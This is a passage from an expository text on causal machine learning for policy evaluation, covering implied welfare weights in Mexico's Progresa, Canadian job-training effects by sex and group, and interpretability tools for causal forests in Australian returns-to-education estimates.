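| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 (1.09 to 1.13) |
| Head ten years older | 0.82 | 0.85 (0.81 to 0.90) |
| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 (0.39 to 0.61) |

Taking gains into account barely changes most of the weights, but it reverses the one for indigenous households. Their consumption rose so much more than other households' did that the ranking is consistent with counting their gains for about a sixth less. If all households had carried equal weight, indigenous households would have ranked even higher.

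### How firm the result for indigenous households is

The interval in the table accounts for sampling error in both the effects and the weights, but not for the researchers' choices about what to include in the model, some of which change the result. When the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, the weight on indigenous households rose above that on others. The same happened when they used only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking, although that interval nearly included equal weights. When they left consumption out, the weights returned to roughly those in the middle column.

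An earlier version of the paper stated that the programme gave indigenous households a lower weight. The final version says that it did not give them a higher one, and that the weight was lower "if anything". Even this is a little strong, given the specifications that suggest a higher weight. But provided the analysis includes consumption, the ranking by itself greatly exaggerates how much Progresa favoured indigenous households. The ranking is therefore weak support for accusing the government of ethnic favouritism, as is the 0.84 for accusing it of ethnic bias.

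### Weights on consumption, schooling and health

The outcome weights need a different reading, because families spend the cash on what they value most. An official who shared a family's priorities would count the cash itself as the benefit and would have no reason to care whether it went on food or school shoes. An outcome weight other than zero therefore suggests that the ranking reflects a different value for that outcome than the families' own, a difference economists call paternalism.

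| Outcome | Implied outcome weight (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Consumption per person (logarithm) | 6.07 (4.04 to 7.19) |
| A missed school day | −0.48 (−1.33 to −0.03) |
| A child's sick day | −0.05 (−0.52 to 0.56) |

The ranking is consistent with placing a much higher value on consumption than families did. The evidence on schooling is borderline, and the estimate for sick days is too imprecise to conclude much from. Björkegren and colleagues calculate that about 55% of the programme's implied value came from the cash transfer itself, 45% from higher consumption, and less than 1% from health and schooling.

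This result is awkward given that the programme's documents stressed the health and education of poor children. It does not mean that officials were indifferent to either, because the figures describe only who came first within a village. The analysis leaves out the conditions attached to the money, which were the main way officials pursued schooling and health.

### Comparing implied values with stated ones

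An official can use these results to check whether a programme reflects the values the government claims for it. Björkegren and colleagues made one such comparison by surveying 429 Mexican residents in 2023 about which households should receive transfers. The median answers implied a weight of about 1.07 for indigenous households, compared with 0.84 in the 1999 ranking. When the government revised the poverty score in 2003, the implied weight rose to about 1.06, close to what residents would later say they wanted. The revision also gave less priority to low incomes. (The survey took place more than two decades after the original ranking, so it can't show what Mexicans wanted in 1999.)

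The method also works forwards. Starting from a set of values, the researchers computed the ranking that would follow and the results to expect if the programme reached the same number of households:

| Values behind the ranking | Consumption, compared with the actual ranking | Missed school days per child, per month | Sick days per young child, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 1999 ranking | – | 0.169 | 0.645 |
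| Residents' stated values | +1.4% | 0.162 | 0.634 |
| Equal welfare weights | +1.6% | 0.169 | 0.649 |
| Only consumption counts | +1.6% | 0.172 | 0.651 |
| Only schooling counts | −0.5% | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Only child health counts | −0.9% | 0.172 | 0.600 |

A minister who cared only about schooling would have to put richer and smaller households first, because their children's attendance responded more. Few ministers would guess this from a poverty score. The table also shows that the choice of values greatly changed who received the money but changed average results only slightly.

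In Rehill and Biddle's terms, an official needs this information, and a list of effects does not provide it. Other people can use it too. In *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a VoxDev article for policy readers, the three researchers suggest that a local organisation could audit a proposed vaccine allocation without the government's permission and take the results to a public hearing. The organisation would still need good estimates of who benefits, which usually means a randomised pilot.

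### When an implied weight is not a value

We can infer what officials valued from this calculation only if they knew who would gain. Progresa's officials drew up the score before the experiment had produced any results. If they believed every household would gain equally, the middle column of the first table describes their values better, and they favoured indigenous households heavily. If they somehow anticipated the effects, the right-hand column describes their values better. The ranking is the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to determine what the officials believed. Björkegren and colleagues accept this, and present the weights as those consistent with the policy, not as a report of anyone's intentions. Officials who are surprised by the weights can then change the policy.

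Administrative convenience can also be mistaken for a value. The statistical formula behind the score used characteristics that predicted low income. A household head with a middle-school education was presumably a good sign that a family was not poor, so the formula marked such families down. In the model, the programme therefore appears to give them about half the welfare weight of other families with the same recorded income. But officials may have distrusted reported incomes and used education as a check. Politics could have a similar effect. If a government enrolled the villages of loyal mayors first and families there happened to be large, an analyst without data on the mayors would conclude that the government preferred large families.

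In a related example from the paper, officials favour needy households, but the data contain no good measure of need. If needy households also spend more of a grant on food, the model may make it look as if officials value food consumption, when they were only trying to reach the needy.

Errors in the estimated effects cause errors in the weights. If the model had overstated how much indigenous households gained, it would have understated their weight. The researchers checked for this with simulations and a statistical correction for noisy estimates, and the results changed little. Effects on neighbours were harder to account for. Families in Progresa shared some of the benefits with untreated households in their villages, mostly through gifts and loans, and the experiment measured this only on average. If indigenous families shared more than others, officials had another reason to prioritise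 them, which would wrongly appear in the model as a higher weight. The model also assumes that any outcome missing from the data was either unaffected by the programme or of no interest to the government.

### Asking people to choose

Another way to learn what people value is to show them the consequences of each option and ask which they prefer. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) did this in *Learning to Be Fair* for a hypothetical programme of free rides to court. In the United States, people who miss a court date may be arrested and jailed for weeks, and some miss theirs because they have no way to get there.

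The conflict arises because giving rides where they most increase attendance per dollar favours clients who live near the courthouse, and Vietnamese clients tend to live farther away than white clients. The researchers used records of 65,193 court dates from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, and assumed that anyone given a ride would appear. With $50,000 a year, getting the most people to court would mean spending an average of $6.86 on each white client and $4.54 on each Vietnamese client. Requiring equal spending would remove the gap, but more people would miss court.

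Chohlas-Wood and colleagues put a simplified version of this choice to 297 Americans. They described a place with 5,000 Black and 5,000 white clients, where Black clients lived farther from court, and offered five ways to divide the budget. One option produced the most court appearances, and another split the money equally between the two groups. A large majority would give up some appearances to spend more on Black clients. Democrats and Republicans both favoured roughly equal spending on average, but opinions varied widely within each party.

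Answers like these can go into a formula. For a preference about spending, it is

U = average benefit per person − λ × Σ |spending per person in a group − spending per person overall|

The sum runs over the groups, and λ is how much the respondent dislikes unequal spending. Suppose one plan for the 10,000 clients spends $7 on each white client and $3 on each Black client and produces 900 extra appearances, or 0.090 per person. Another spends $5 on everybody and produces 860, or 0.086 per person. The first plan's penalty is λ × (2 + 2), so a respondent who prefers the second must have a λ above 0.001. A few more choices would narrow the range of possible values for λ, and a computer can then find the best plan for that λ within the budget. Unlike a rule that fixes each group's share in advance, this method lets the choice of plan depend on how many fewer appearances equal spending would produce.

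Because respondents see the consequences before they choose, researchers don't have to guess what they believed about the effects. That avoids the main weakness of the Progresa calculation, but answers about an imaginary programme have no consequences for the respondent, whereas a government's ranking affects who receives real money. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues add that people may be unwilling to say openly how they would trade racial equality against other goals. Researchers can instead offer pairs of realistic scenarios and infer the trade-off from the choices. Respondents who answer honestly still disagree with one another, and an official who uses their average is making a value judgement too.

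A government could use both methods by asking officials and residents what they want before it designs a programme, then calculating the weights implied by the proposed ranking and checking whether they match what people said. Both methods are limited to the options being considered, however. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that discouraging judges from ordering arrests when someone misses a court date may be a simpler and more effective way to keep people out of jail than dividing up a budget for rides to court.

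## Job training in Canada: effects by sex, ethnicity, disability and migration status

Canada's federal government has written one of its priorities into law, whereas researchers in Mexico had to infer the government's priorities from a ranking of households. The Canadian Gender Budgeting Act of 2018 is meant to ensure that the government considers gender and diversity when it allocates public money. Since 2011 the government has also been committed to doing this through a method called Gender-Based Analysis Plus. The "Plus" refers to other characteristics, such as age, disability, ethnicity, Indigenous identity and immigration status.

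An official needs more than an average effect to carry out such an analysis of job training. Employment and Social Development Canada, the federal department responsible for employment programmes, therefore tried a causal forest. Its *Gender-Based Analysis Plus Exploratory Evaluation Study on Selected Labour Market Programs* (2023) estimated effects separately for women and men within groups such as recent immigrants and people with disabilities. The people in the data had entered the programmes about a decade earlier, so the model did not affect who got a place. The aim was to show decision-makers "what works for whom", which is very close to the purpose Rehill and Biddle have in mind.

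### The programmes and the comparisons

The study covers two programmes that the provinces and territories run with federal money. Skills Development helps unemployed people pay for classroom training. Targeted Wage Subsidies pay employers to take on people they would not ordinarily hire. The study also covers the Opportunities Fund for Persons with Disabilities, a smaller federal programme that offers both kinds of help.

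The department linked programme records to unemployment-insurance and tax data for people who started between 2010 and 2012, and followed them until 2018. The linked data covered more than 75 characteristics of each person, including five years of past earnings and benefits. The outcomes were yearly earnings, the chance of having a job in a given year, and the chance of relying on government income support, all averaged over the five years after participation.

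The department used the modified causal forest developed by the economist Michael Lechner. It changes how the trees split the data to better account for differences between participants and non-participants. It also calculates individual, group and average effects from the same weights, so evaluators can test whether effects differ between groups.

Places were not assigned at random, so the department had to choose suitable comparison groups. It compared participants who were receiving unemployment insurance when they started ("active claimants") with eligible claimants who did not take part. It could not identify non-participants for those whose benefits had already ended ("former claimants"), so it compared them with people who had received only brief help, such as job-search advice.

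The choice of comparison group changes what an effect means. Among active claimants, training raised the earnings of male recent immigrants by $2,535 a year. Among former claimants the estimate was −$947, which could easily be due to chance. This second estimate compares training with brief job-search help, so even if it were exact, it would mean that training did less for these men than that help, not that it left them poorer than no help. The department warns that results for different programmes are not directly comparable, but it also says in its executive summary that readers can see which programmes work best for each group.

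Unmeasured confounding is a further problem. The department acknowledges that participants may have differed from non-participants in ability, health or motivation. For some groups it also lacked information that matters a great deal, such as the severity of a disability or an immigrant's command of English or French. If the resulting bias differs between women and men, it distorts the comparison between them:

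estimated gap = true gap + (bias for women − bias for men)

For example, employers might have chosen immigrant men with good English for subsidised jobs but given less weight to immigrant women's English. The men would then have earned more than the comparison group even without the subsidy, and the estimates would wrongly show a larger benefit from the subsidy for men than for women.

### Effects by group

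The table shows the estimated effects on the yearly earnings of active claimants. "Visible minority" is the Canadian government's term for people who are neither white nor Indigenous. An asterisk marks effects that differ from zero at the 5% significance level.

| Group | Training, women | Training, men | Wage subsidy, women | Wage subsidy, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or younger | $2,969* | $3,210* | $905 | $1,177 |
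| 31 to 54 | $2,323* | $2,651* | $696 | $710 |
| 55 or older | $3,070* | $2,261* | $1,755* | $1,377 |
| Visible minority | $2,387* | $2,647* | $1,663* | $1,831* |
| People with disabilities | $2,781* | $3,040* | $511 | $382 |
| Indigenous people | $3,013* | $3,420* | $932 | $757 |
| Recent immigrants | $2,127* | $2,535* | $1,281 | $2,577* |

Training raised earnings in every group, by an average of $2,962. Wage subsidies raised earnings by an average of $937, which was not significantly different from zero, but they significantly raised the chance of having a job.

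Which groups training helped most depends on whether an official wants to raise earnings or get people into work. Among men, those aged 55 or older gained the least in earnings, but their chance of having a job rose by 10.1 percentage points, more than for any other group of men.

The department then tested whether the effects on women and men differed within each group. It found only one significant difference, in the earnings of recent immigrants on wage subsidies. Women in this group gained $1,296 less per year than men.

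### Raw and adjusted gaps

In this group, 18% of the men and 8% of the women had their last job before the programme in manufacturing, and 10% of the men and 3% of the women had theirs in construction. Women were more likely to have worked in health care and education. They were also younger, with 23% aged 30 or under, compared with 8% of the men.

The department therefore estimated what the gap would have been if the men's characteristics had been similar to the women's. It used entropy balancing, which weights the men so that their average characteristics match the women's. The gap shrank to $328 and was no longer significant.

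To illustrate this adjustment, suppose a subsidy raises earnings by $3,000 for people from manufacturing and by $1,000 for people from care work, whatever their sex. If 80% of the men and 20% of the women come from manufacturing, the average gain is $2,600 for men and $1,400 for women, a raw gap of $1,200. Reweighting the men so that only 20% come from manufacturing lowers their average gain to $1,400 and removes the gap from the estimate, although the women's actual average gain is still $1,200 less than the men's.

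In general, let pₖ and qₖ be the shares of women and men with characteristics k, and let fₖ and mₖ be the effects on those women and men. Then

raw gap = Σ pₖfₖ − Σ qₖmₖ

adjusted gap = Σ pₖ(fₖ − mₖ)

The adjusted gap gives both sexes the women's mix of characteristics. The rest of the raw gap, Σ (pₖ − qₖ)mₖ, comes from the difference between the two mixes. In the Canadian estimates, this part is $968 of the $1,296, or about three quarters. (Giving both sexes the men's mix instead could produce a different adjusted gap.)

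Which figure an official needs depends on the question:

| Question | Figure that answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the subsidy raise women's earnings by less than men's? | Raw gap, $1,296 |
| Does it do less for women than for men with similar records? | Adjusted gap, $328 |
| Would women gain more if the programme placed them in other industries? | Neither |

Someone who wants to narrow the earnings gap between immigrant women and men needs the raw figure and what each group would have earned without the subsidy. For that aim, it doesn't matter whether women gained less because of their sex or because of the industries they came from.

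The adjusted figure is more useful to someone who suspects that programme staff or employers treat women worse than similar men. But a small adjusted gap does not show that women were treated fairly, because the characteristics it adjusts for may result from unfair treatment. If employers in construction refuse to hire women, few women will have worked in construction, and adjusting for industry removes the consequences of that refusal from the gap. An official who objects to the refusal would want to count those consequences but might see no injustice in a part of the gap that arose because the women were younger, and the $968 does not separate the two.

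It also does not show what would happen if women changed industries. People from manufacturing may gain more from training because they are older or have different skills. If so, a woman who moved from a clinic to a factory would not get the same gain.

Employment and Social Development Canada's shorter accounts of the study could lead readers to opposite conclusions about whether wage subsidies favour immigrant men. Its public *Summary* reports that male recent immigrants gained $2,577 from wage subsidies, the largest increase of any group, but doesn't mention the adjustment. In 2024 slides with the same title as the full study, staff presented both gaps but misread one, concluding that there were "no gender differences in the program impacts".

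Employment and Social Development Canada has since made the second reading a rule. *A Practical Guide to Implement Modified Causal Forests* (2026), its set of training slides for evaluators, states that if a group's difference from the average becomes insignificant after adjustment for other characteristics, there is "no evidence of effect heterogeneity". It would be more accurate to conclude that there is no evidence of a difference beyond what those characteristics account for. Adjustment can also increase a difference. In the guide's worked example, which uses synthetic data, it raises women's advantage over the average participant from $566 to $700.

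### One significant gap among sixty

The main text of the 2023 study reports effects for 20 groups: seven for training, seven for wage subsidies and six for the disability fund. With three outcomes for each group, that makes 60 comparisons between women and men. The department found one difference that was significant at the 5% level, fewer than the three or so expected by chance if the programmes affected women and men identically.

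If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false finding would be

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The 60 comparisons are not independent, because the same person can appear in several groups and people who find jobs usually earn more. The 95% figure is therefore a rough guide, but one significant gap out of 60 is not surprising. An annex adds 42 comparisons for former claimants, none of them significant. Among former claimants who were recent immigrants, women gained slightly more from wage subsidies than men did ($3,246 against $3,150), although the comparison group there was different.

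A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which here would lower the threshold from 5% to about 0.08%. The department's table marks the $1,296 gap as significant at 5% but not at 1%, while the text of the 2024 slides gives 1%. The gap would not meet the corrected threshold at either reported level.

There may still be a gap after adjustment. The study does not give a margin of error for the raw gap, but the significance marking in the table implies a standard error of roughly $500 to $660, so the true raw gap could plausibly be close to zero or well over $2,000. If the adjusted gap is about as uncertain, the data are compatible with anything from women gaining over $600 more than men to women gaining $1,300 less. That range includes the full raw gap, so the loss of significance after adjustment is weak evidence that the characteristics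 explain the gap.

A strict threshold protects officials from acting on chance differences, but it also makes them more likely to overlook a real disadvantage. How much evidence to require depends on which mistake is worse, as Rudner argued about accepting hypotheses. The department could have left that decision to the officials by publishing all 60 gaps with their margins of error. Instead, it published the effects with asterisks for significance, so a reader can calculate each gap but not how uncertain it is.

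Employment and Social Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Opportunities Fund for Persons with Disabilities, 2025* (2025) uses the same method on people who started between 2015 and 2017. It estimates an earnings gain of $2,002 for women and $1,332 for men. Only the men's gain is statistically significant, even though the women's is larger, and neither differs significantly from the average. An official who looked only at the asterisks marking significance might wrongly conclude that the fund helps men and not women.

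### Different treatments behind one label

Women and men may also gain different amounts because they receive different training. In Heiler and Knaus's example, men trained for trades and women for lower-paid service jobs within the same vocational programme.

The Canadian labels are just as broad. According to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Horizontal Evaluation of the Labour Market Development Agreements*, Skills Development can pay for literacy classes, language lessons, a short course or a full occupational qualification. A wage subsidy can last 16 to 52 weeks and cover between half and all of a worker's pay. When someone receives several services less than six months apart, the department groups them under the name of the longest one.

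If a programme has several versions, then

group effect = Σ (share of the group that receives version v × effect of version v on the group)

The 2025 evaluation of the disability fund shows how much the first term could matter. Subsidised work experience raised participants' earnings by an estimated $2,489 a year, compared with $196 for job-search and similar assistance on its own. Suppose each service has the same effect in two groups. If half of the first group and 20% of the second get subsidised work experience, and everyone else gets assistance only, the first group gains about $1,340 a year on average and the second about $650.

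The second group would be better served by more subsidised jobs, but an official who saw only those two averages might conclude that the fund suits the group badly and look for something else to offer it. To avoid this mistake, Heiler and Knaus propose estimating the effect of each version, then comparing the groups as if they had received the same mix. This requires records of which version each person received, and enough people in each version. The 2023 study could not do this for the disability fund, which had too few participants to analyse training and wage subsidies separately.

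Entropy balancing does not solve this problem, because it matches women and men on their circumstances before the programme. If a caseworker sends a man to a building firm and a woman with the same record to a shop, any resulting difference in their gains remains in the adjusted gap. Part of the $328 could therefore reflect unequal treatment within the programme, which many people would want a gender analysis to detect.

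### The claim that 92% gained

The 2023 study estimated that training had a positive effect on earnings for 92% of active claimants who took part. It reports that 92% earned more as a result, but the share of individual estimates above zero is not the share of people who gained. The same is true of Strittmatter's 75% in Connecticut.

The percentage also depends on how finely the model divides people. If the department had fitted a model that used no personal characteristics, everyone's estimate would have been $2,962, and by the same reasoning 100% of participants would have gained. A model that fits small differences in the data too closely would understate the percentage, because chance would push many estimates below zero.

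An earlier analysis by the department's staff shows how unstable the percentage is. *Heterogeneous causal effects of labour market programs* (Handouyahia, Rikhi and colleagues, 2024), which was done before the 2023 study but published after it, applied a modified causal forest to the same training programme and years of entry. It followed people for four years instead of five and used a 40% sample of participants. It found that 68% of the estimated effects on earnings were positive.

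The share of positive estimates rose from 68% in the earlier analysis to 92% in 2023 mostly because the estimates lie closer together. The increase in the average effect, from $1,997 to $2,962, accounts for only a small part of the rise. The earlier estimates had a standard deviation of $4,880. The department describes the 2023 estimates as almost normally distributed, which implies a standard deviation of about $2,070, given their average and the 92% above zero. If the average had risen but the standard deviation had stayed at $4,880, only about 73% of the estimates would have been positive.

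The spread may be narrower because a larger sample reduced noise, because different settings made the forest average each person with more neighbours, or because people's gains had become more alike by the fifth year. Only the last of these would mean that the effects of training had changed. Evaluators could only put bounds on the true share who gained, as with Connecticut's Jobs First.

The results for particular groups also changed, which matters more for fairness. The table compares the estimated yearly earnings gains. The group figures for the 2023 study are averages of its separate results, weighted by number of participants.

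| Group | Earlier analysis | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | $1,997 | $2,962 |
| Women | $1,390 | about $2,580 |
| Men | $2,540 | about $2,850 |
| People with disabilities | $978 | about $2,910 |
| Recent immigrants | $1,015 | about $2,360 |

(In the 2023 column, women and men both fall below the figure for all participants. The overall figure covers participants only, whereas the group effects may be averages over non-participants too.)

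In the earlier analysis, men gained $1,150 more than women, and both differed significantly from the average. The department's older matching method, which compares participants with similar non-participants, gave gains of $3,291 for men and $1,964 for women, a larger gap. In the 2023 study, the gap was about $270, and none of the gender differences within groups was significant. People with disabilities gained about half as much as the average participant in the earlier analysis and almost the same as the average in the 2023 study.

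An official concerned about women or disabled people would draw different conclusions from the two analyses. The department describes the 2023 training results as consistent with its previous evaluation, which is accurate for the direction of the effects but not for the gap between women and men. Differences between the samples may account for part of the change. For instance, recent immigrants made up 11% of the earlier sample but about 4% of the training participants counted in the 2023 study, so the two analyses may have defined the group differently.

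The department still teaches evaluators to count winners and losers from individual estimates. Its February 2026 training slides describe 83% of participants in the synthetic data as "better off" and 17% as "worse off", based on whether their estimates are above or below zero. Yet in a footnote near the start of the same slides, the department correctly warns that evaluators cannot directly compute individual effects. An accurate description of the earlier result would be that 92% of participants had records for which the model estimated a positive average effect. An official who read that description would be less likely to assume that only 8% of trainees had lost out.

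### Missing attributes and small groups

The department's gender analysis relied on records of each person's sex because it had no data on gender, so the results cannot show how the programmes affected transgender or non-binary people specifically. The department suggests adding census data in future.

The data on other attributes were crude and relied on people to report whether they belonged to a visible minority, had a disability or were Indigenous. Among recent immigrants on wage subsidies, only 16% of the women and 18% of the men were recorded as members of a visible minority. These shares are implausibly low, since most recent immigrants to Canada come from Asia and Africa, and many people presumably did not answer. The visible-minority results may therefore describe only those who identified themselves, while the comparison group includes visible-minority members who did not.

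The visible-minority category also combines people with very different experiences of work. *Gender-based analysis plus*, Employment and Social Development Canada's progress report for 2024–25, describes a course and other tools to help staff consider the circumstances of Black communities in particular. The variables listed for the 2023 study include a single visible-minority indicator, which cannot distinguish a Black participant from a Chinese one.

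The data also have a less obvious gap in education, which the department inferred from the occupation of a person's last job rather than from their own qualifications. An engineer from abroad who drove a taxi in Toronto would appear to have a taxi driver's education. Adjusting for immigrant women's characteristics therefore can't show whether they gained less because employers ignored their foreign degrees. The department says it would like information on the relevance of immigrants' credentials.

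Even with more detailed records, some groups would still be very small. The $1,296 gap comes from a group of 133 women and 146 men. Of the women, 21 reported belonging to a visible minority and one reported a disability. For comparison, 1,542 female and 1,968 male recent immigrants took part in training. The forest can supplement a small group with similar people outside it, but this can pull the group's estimate towards theirs. Persson and colleagues test for this bias.

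Canada's Privacy Act also restricts what the department can collect, because a federal institution may collect personal information only if it relates directly to one of its programmes or activities. A department cannot record every jobseeker's gender identity and ethnic origin just in case the data prove useful. It could make a better case for collecting them to evaluate a particular programme, but it would have to decide in advance which groups' outcomes it needs to know about. If someone later asks about another group, there may be no data on it.

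### From estimates to decisions

Federal evaluators produced these estimates, but the provinces and territories design and deliver most of the training. A finding about immigrant women would therefore have to reach several governments before it changed many courses. The OECD says the provinces and territories must consult employers, workers and others each year about the right mix of programmes.

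The 2023 study tested the method, and its conclusions are about collecting better data, using causal forests in future evaluations and adding interviews to explain the results. It does not recommend changing any group's access to training or subsidies. In response to the wider evaluation that included the earlier forest analysis, the department promised to hold discussions with the provinces and work on data quality, both by 2024, but neither commitment was about a particular group's results.

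Employment and Social Development Canada has started using modified causal forests in its regular work, in place of the older matching approach (*Cost-benefit analysis for labour market programs*, 2026). The 2025 evaluation of the disability fund used this method and provides the clearest link between group effects and a decision.

That evaluation found gains in employment and earnings for every group, with some differences in size. The fund raised the chance of having a job by 6.7 percentage points on average, but by only 5.0 points for racialised people and 2.4 for people with developmental disabilities. The evaluators recommended more support for participants facing complex barriers. The department agreed. It plans to consult disability organisations by December 2026 and introduce pilot projects by April 2028 for people who need longer or more intensive help. A briefing note, Employment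 and Social Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Opportunities Fund for Persons with Disabilities* (2025), went to a senior associate deputy minister "For Decision" in December 2025.

The recommendation was based only partly on the forest's estimates. It includes people with physical disabilities among those facing barriers, although their estimated earnings gain of $2,889 was the highest of any group in the evaluation. The case for helping them came from interviews and focus groups, where participants described inaccessible workplaces, poor transport and employers who would not accommodate a mobility aid. Ranking the groups by estimated effect would not have revealed these problems, because people can gain a great deal from a programme and still face barriers that it does not remove.

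## Returns to education in Australia: a model no one can read

The Canadian evaluators chose their groups in advance and could publish an estimate for each. A causal forest also picks up patterns that nobody specified, but these are spread across thousands of decision trees, so an official needs a tool to extract them. In *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning*, Rehill and Biddle tried the main tools on the familiar question of how much education adds to people's incomes.

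The data came from the 2021–22 wave of the Household, Income and Labour Dynamics in Australia (HILDA) survey. Rehill and Biddle analysed them twice, first for a preprint and then for the article they published in 2024. The treatment differs between the two versions:

| | Preprint | Published article |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | One more year of education | A bachelor's degree, compared with finishing high school only |
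| People | 15,360 | 7,874 |
| Characteristics used | 34 | 33 |
| Trees in the forest | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Average effect on income (standard error) | $5,753 ($316) | $20,455 ($2,001) |

The averages are compatible, since three or four extra years at the preprint's rate would add $17,000 to $23,000 (all figures are in Australian dollars). Rehill and Biddle chose the example to show how the tools behave, and present neither average as a serious estimate. People were not randomly assigned to stay in education, and HILDA probably lacks important confounders, because most of what it records about life before graduation is family background.

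### Usability and accountability

Rehill and Biddle separate two reasons for wanting to understand a model. Usability is transparency for analysts and officials, who need to learn from the model what a policy does and to notice when the modelling has gone wrong. Accountability is transparency for people subject to the policy, who may want an explanation of a decision and a chance to contest it.

Making a model easier to use can make accountability harder. When a person makes the decision, the model affects the public only through what that person concluded from it. Suppose an education minister reads a single finding, that women gain less than men from an extra year of education, and funds a scheme for women. A critic can check that finding without examining the forest's inner workings. Now suppose the minister spends a week exploring charts of how returns vary with age, sex and parents'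 jobs, and then cuts funding for mature students. The critic has to work out which patterns the minister saw, which were real and which influenced the decision.

A department could reduce this conflict by publishing every chart and table that the minister used. Critics would then have the same evidence as the minister, though they still wouldn't know the minister's reasoning.

In his doctoral thesis, *Essays on public policy evaluation with the causal forest*, Rehill argues that usability is by far the greater concern in policy evaluation. This follows if only the official's judgement matters. It is less convincing under the wider definition, in which a fair model must also help citizens make their own judgements.

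### SHAP values

SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", divides one person's estimate among that person's characteristics. It borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the payoff is the gap between the person's estimated effect and the average effect, and the players are the characteristics:

φⱼ = Σ over S of [|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

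φⱼ is the share that goes to characteristic j, p is the number of characteristics, and S runs over every set of characteristics that leaves out j. v(S) is the model's estimate when it knows only the characteristics in S. The formula amounts to revealing the characteristics one at a time, noting how much the estimate moves when j appears, and averaging over every possible order.

Suppose the average return is $6,000 and a model estimates $11,000 for a man born in 1963. The model would estimate $7,500 from his sex alone and $8,000 from his birth year alone.

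| Order | Change from sex | Change from birth year |
|---|---|---|
| Sex first | +$1,500 | +$3,500 |
| Birth year first | +$3,000 | +$2,000 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +$2,250 | +$2,750 |

The two values add up to the $5,000 difference between him and the average. The preprint includes a similar real case, a man born in 1963 whose estimated return was almost double the average, mainly because of his age and sex.

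Across the whole sample, the SHAP values in both versions indicated higher returns for men, but they differed on family background. In the preprint, people whose parents had high-status jobs gained more from an extra year of education, whereas in the published article, people whose fathers had high-status jobs gained less from a degree. Both could be true, because an extra year of education and a degree are different treatments. But a minister deciding whether to subsidise students from poorer families would draw opposite conclusions from the two charts.

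SHAP also may not suit causal forests. Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist (2026) explain in *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* that the fast version of SHAP works on models that add up the predictions of separate trees, whereas a causal forest pools the trees' weights and then computes a single ratio. For example, a forest might have two trees. In one, the link between education and income is 600 and the variation in education is 0.2, which gives an effect of $3,000. In the other, the figures are 400 and 0.05, which gives $8,000. Averaging the trees' effects gives $5,500, but the forest's estimate is (600 + 400) / (0.2 + 0.05) = $4,000. An explanation that assumes the trees add up would explain the $5,500 average instead of the forest's estimate.

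To produce SHAP values, Rehill and Biddle switched to different software, which lacked some features of the standard package. Because the calculation is slow, they also used 1,000 trees instead of 50,000. The charts therefore describe a smaller, slightly different forest than the one used for the headline estimates.

Even valid SHAP values would be of limited help to an official. Each set explains one person's estimate, and a chart of thousands of sets is hard to read beyond the few strongest patterns. The values also describe how estimates differ between people, not what causes the difference. If men gain more from a degree because they study engineering more often, a large SHAP value for sex does not mean that employers reward men and women differently for the same degree. For accountability, the values could help someone check whether the model's handling of their own case looks sensible,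 but they cannot explain how an official turned the estimates into a policy.

### Variable importance and the score of zero

The standard software offers a simpler summary, which counts how often the trees split on each characteristic. Splits near the top of a tree count for more, and by default the measure excludes splits below the fourth level. The scores add up to one.

| Characteristic | Preprint | Published article |
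|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 0.524 | 0.234 |
| Father's occupational status | 0.047 | 0.131 |
| Sex | 0.083 | 0.015 |
| Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander origin | 0.000 | 0.000 |

An official could easily read the last row as a finding that education benefits Indigenous Australians as much as anyone else. The score doesn't support that. A causal tree chooses the split with the highest value of (n₁ × n₂ / n²) × (difference in effects)², so small groups start at a large disadvantage. Suppose 3% of the people in a dataset belong to a minority whose return is $5,000 below everyone else's, and that returns differ by $2,000 between the older and younger halves of the sample:

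split by minority status: 0.03 × 0.97 × 5,000² = 727,500

split by age: 0.5 × 0.5 × 2,000² = 1,000,000

The tree splits by age, although the minority's disadvantage is two and a half times as large as the gap between age groups. For the tree to split by minority status instead, that disadvantage would have to be almost $5,900. Causal forests also usually require each side of a split to contain a minimum share of people, which can prevent a tree from separating a very small group near the top, where splits count most.

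Patinier and colleagues also point out that counting splits favours characteristics with many possible values and underrates yes-or-no ones. A tree can split people by date of birth at thousands of points, and more than once on the same path, but it can split them by a yes-or-no answer only once on any path. Other characteristics can also stand in for a group. If Indigenous respondents differ from others in their parents' jobs or number of siblings, the trees may capture part of the difference between the groups through those variables instead of through Indigenous status.

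A high score would not be much more informative, because it doesn't show whether a group gains more or less. Rehill and Biddle add that heavy use of a sensitive attribute may be a sign of discrimination in a predictive model, but in a causal model it may mean the forest has detected a disadvantage that an official should know about. They see the scores as a starting point for deciding what to examine next.

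### One tree instead of 50,000

A single decision tree is easy to follow, provided it is small. An official can trace a path through it, such as "born before 1975, male, father in a professional job", and read off an estimate. Rehill and Biddle therefore measured how much accuracy they would lose by replacing the forest with one tree. As nobody knows the true effects, they compared each smaller model with the full forest:

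error = average of |(forest's estimate − smaller model's estimate) / forest's estimate|

For a single tree, the average error was over 50% in the preprint and 107% in the published article. These averages probably exaggerate the problem, because the measure divides by the forest's estimate. If the forest estimates $200 for someone and the tree estimates $2,200, the error is 1,000%, and a few such errors can greatly raise the average.

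The preprint also uses a measure without this weakness, called R-loss:

R-loss = average of [(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) − (Wᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) × τ̂(Xᵢ)]²

This score measures how poorly the estimated effect accounts for the part of each person's income that the nuisance model did not predict, so lower is better. The table shows how much worse each model did than the full forest.

| Model | Extra R-loss, in millions |
|---|---|
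| 1,000 trees | 2.5 |
| 100 trees | 10.4 |
| 10 trees | 100.4 |
| 1 tree | 111.2 |
| 1 distilled tree | 10.6 |

The total loss is about 3,521 million, mostly because incomes vary for reasons unrelated to education, so even the single tree's extra loss is only 3% of the total. The comparison between models is still informative. The distilled tree removes roughly 90% of that extra loss and does about as well as a forest of 100 trees.

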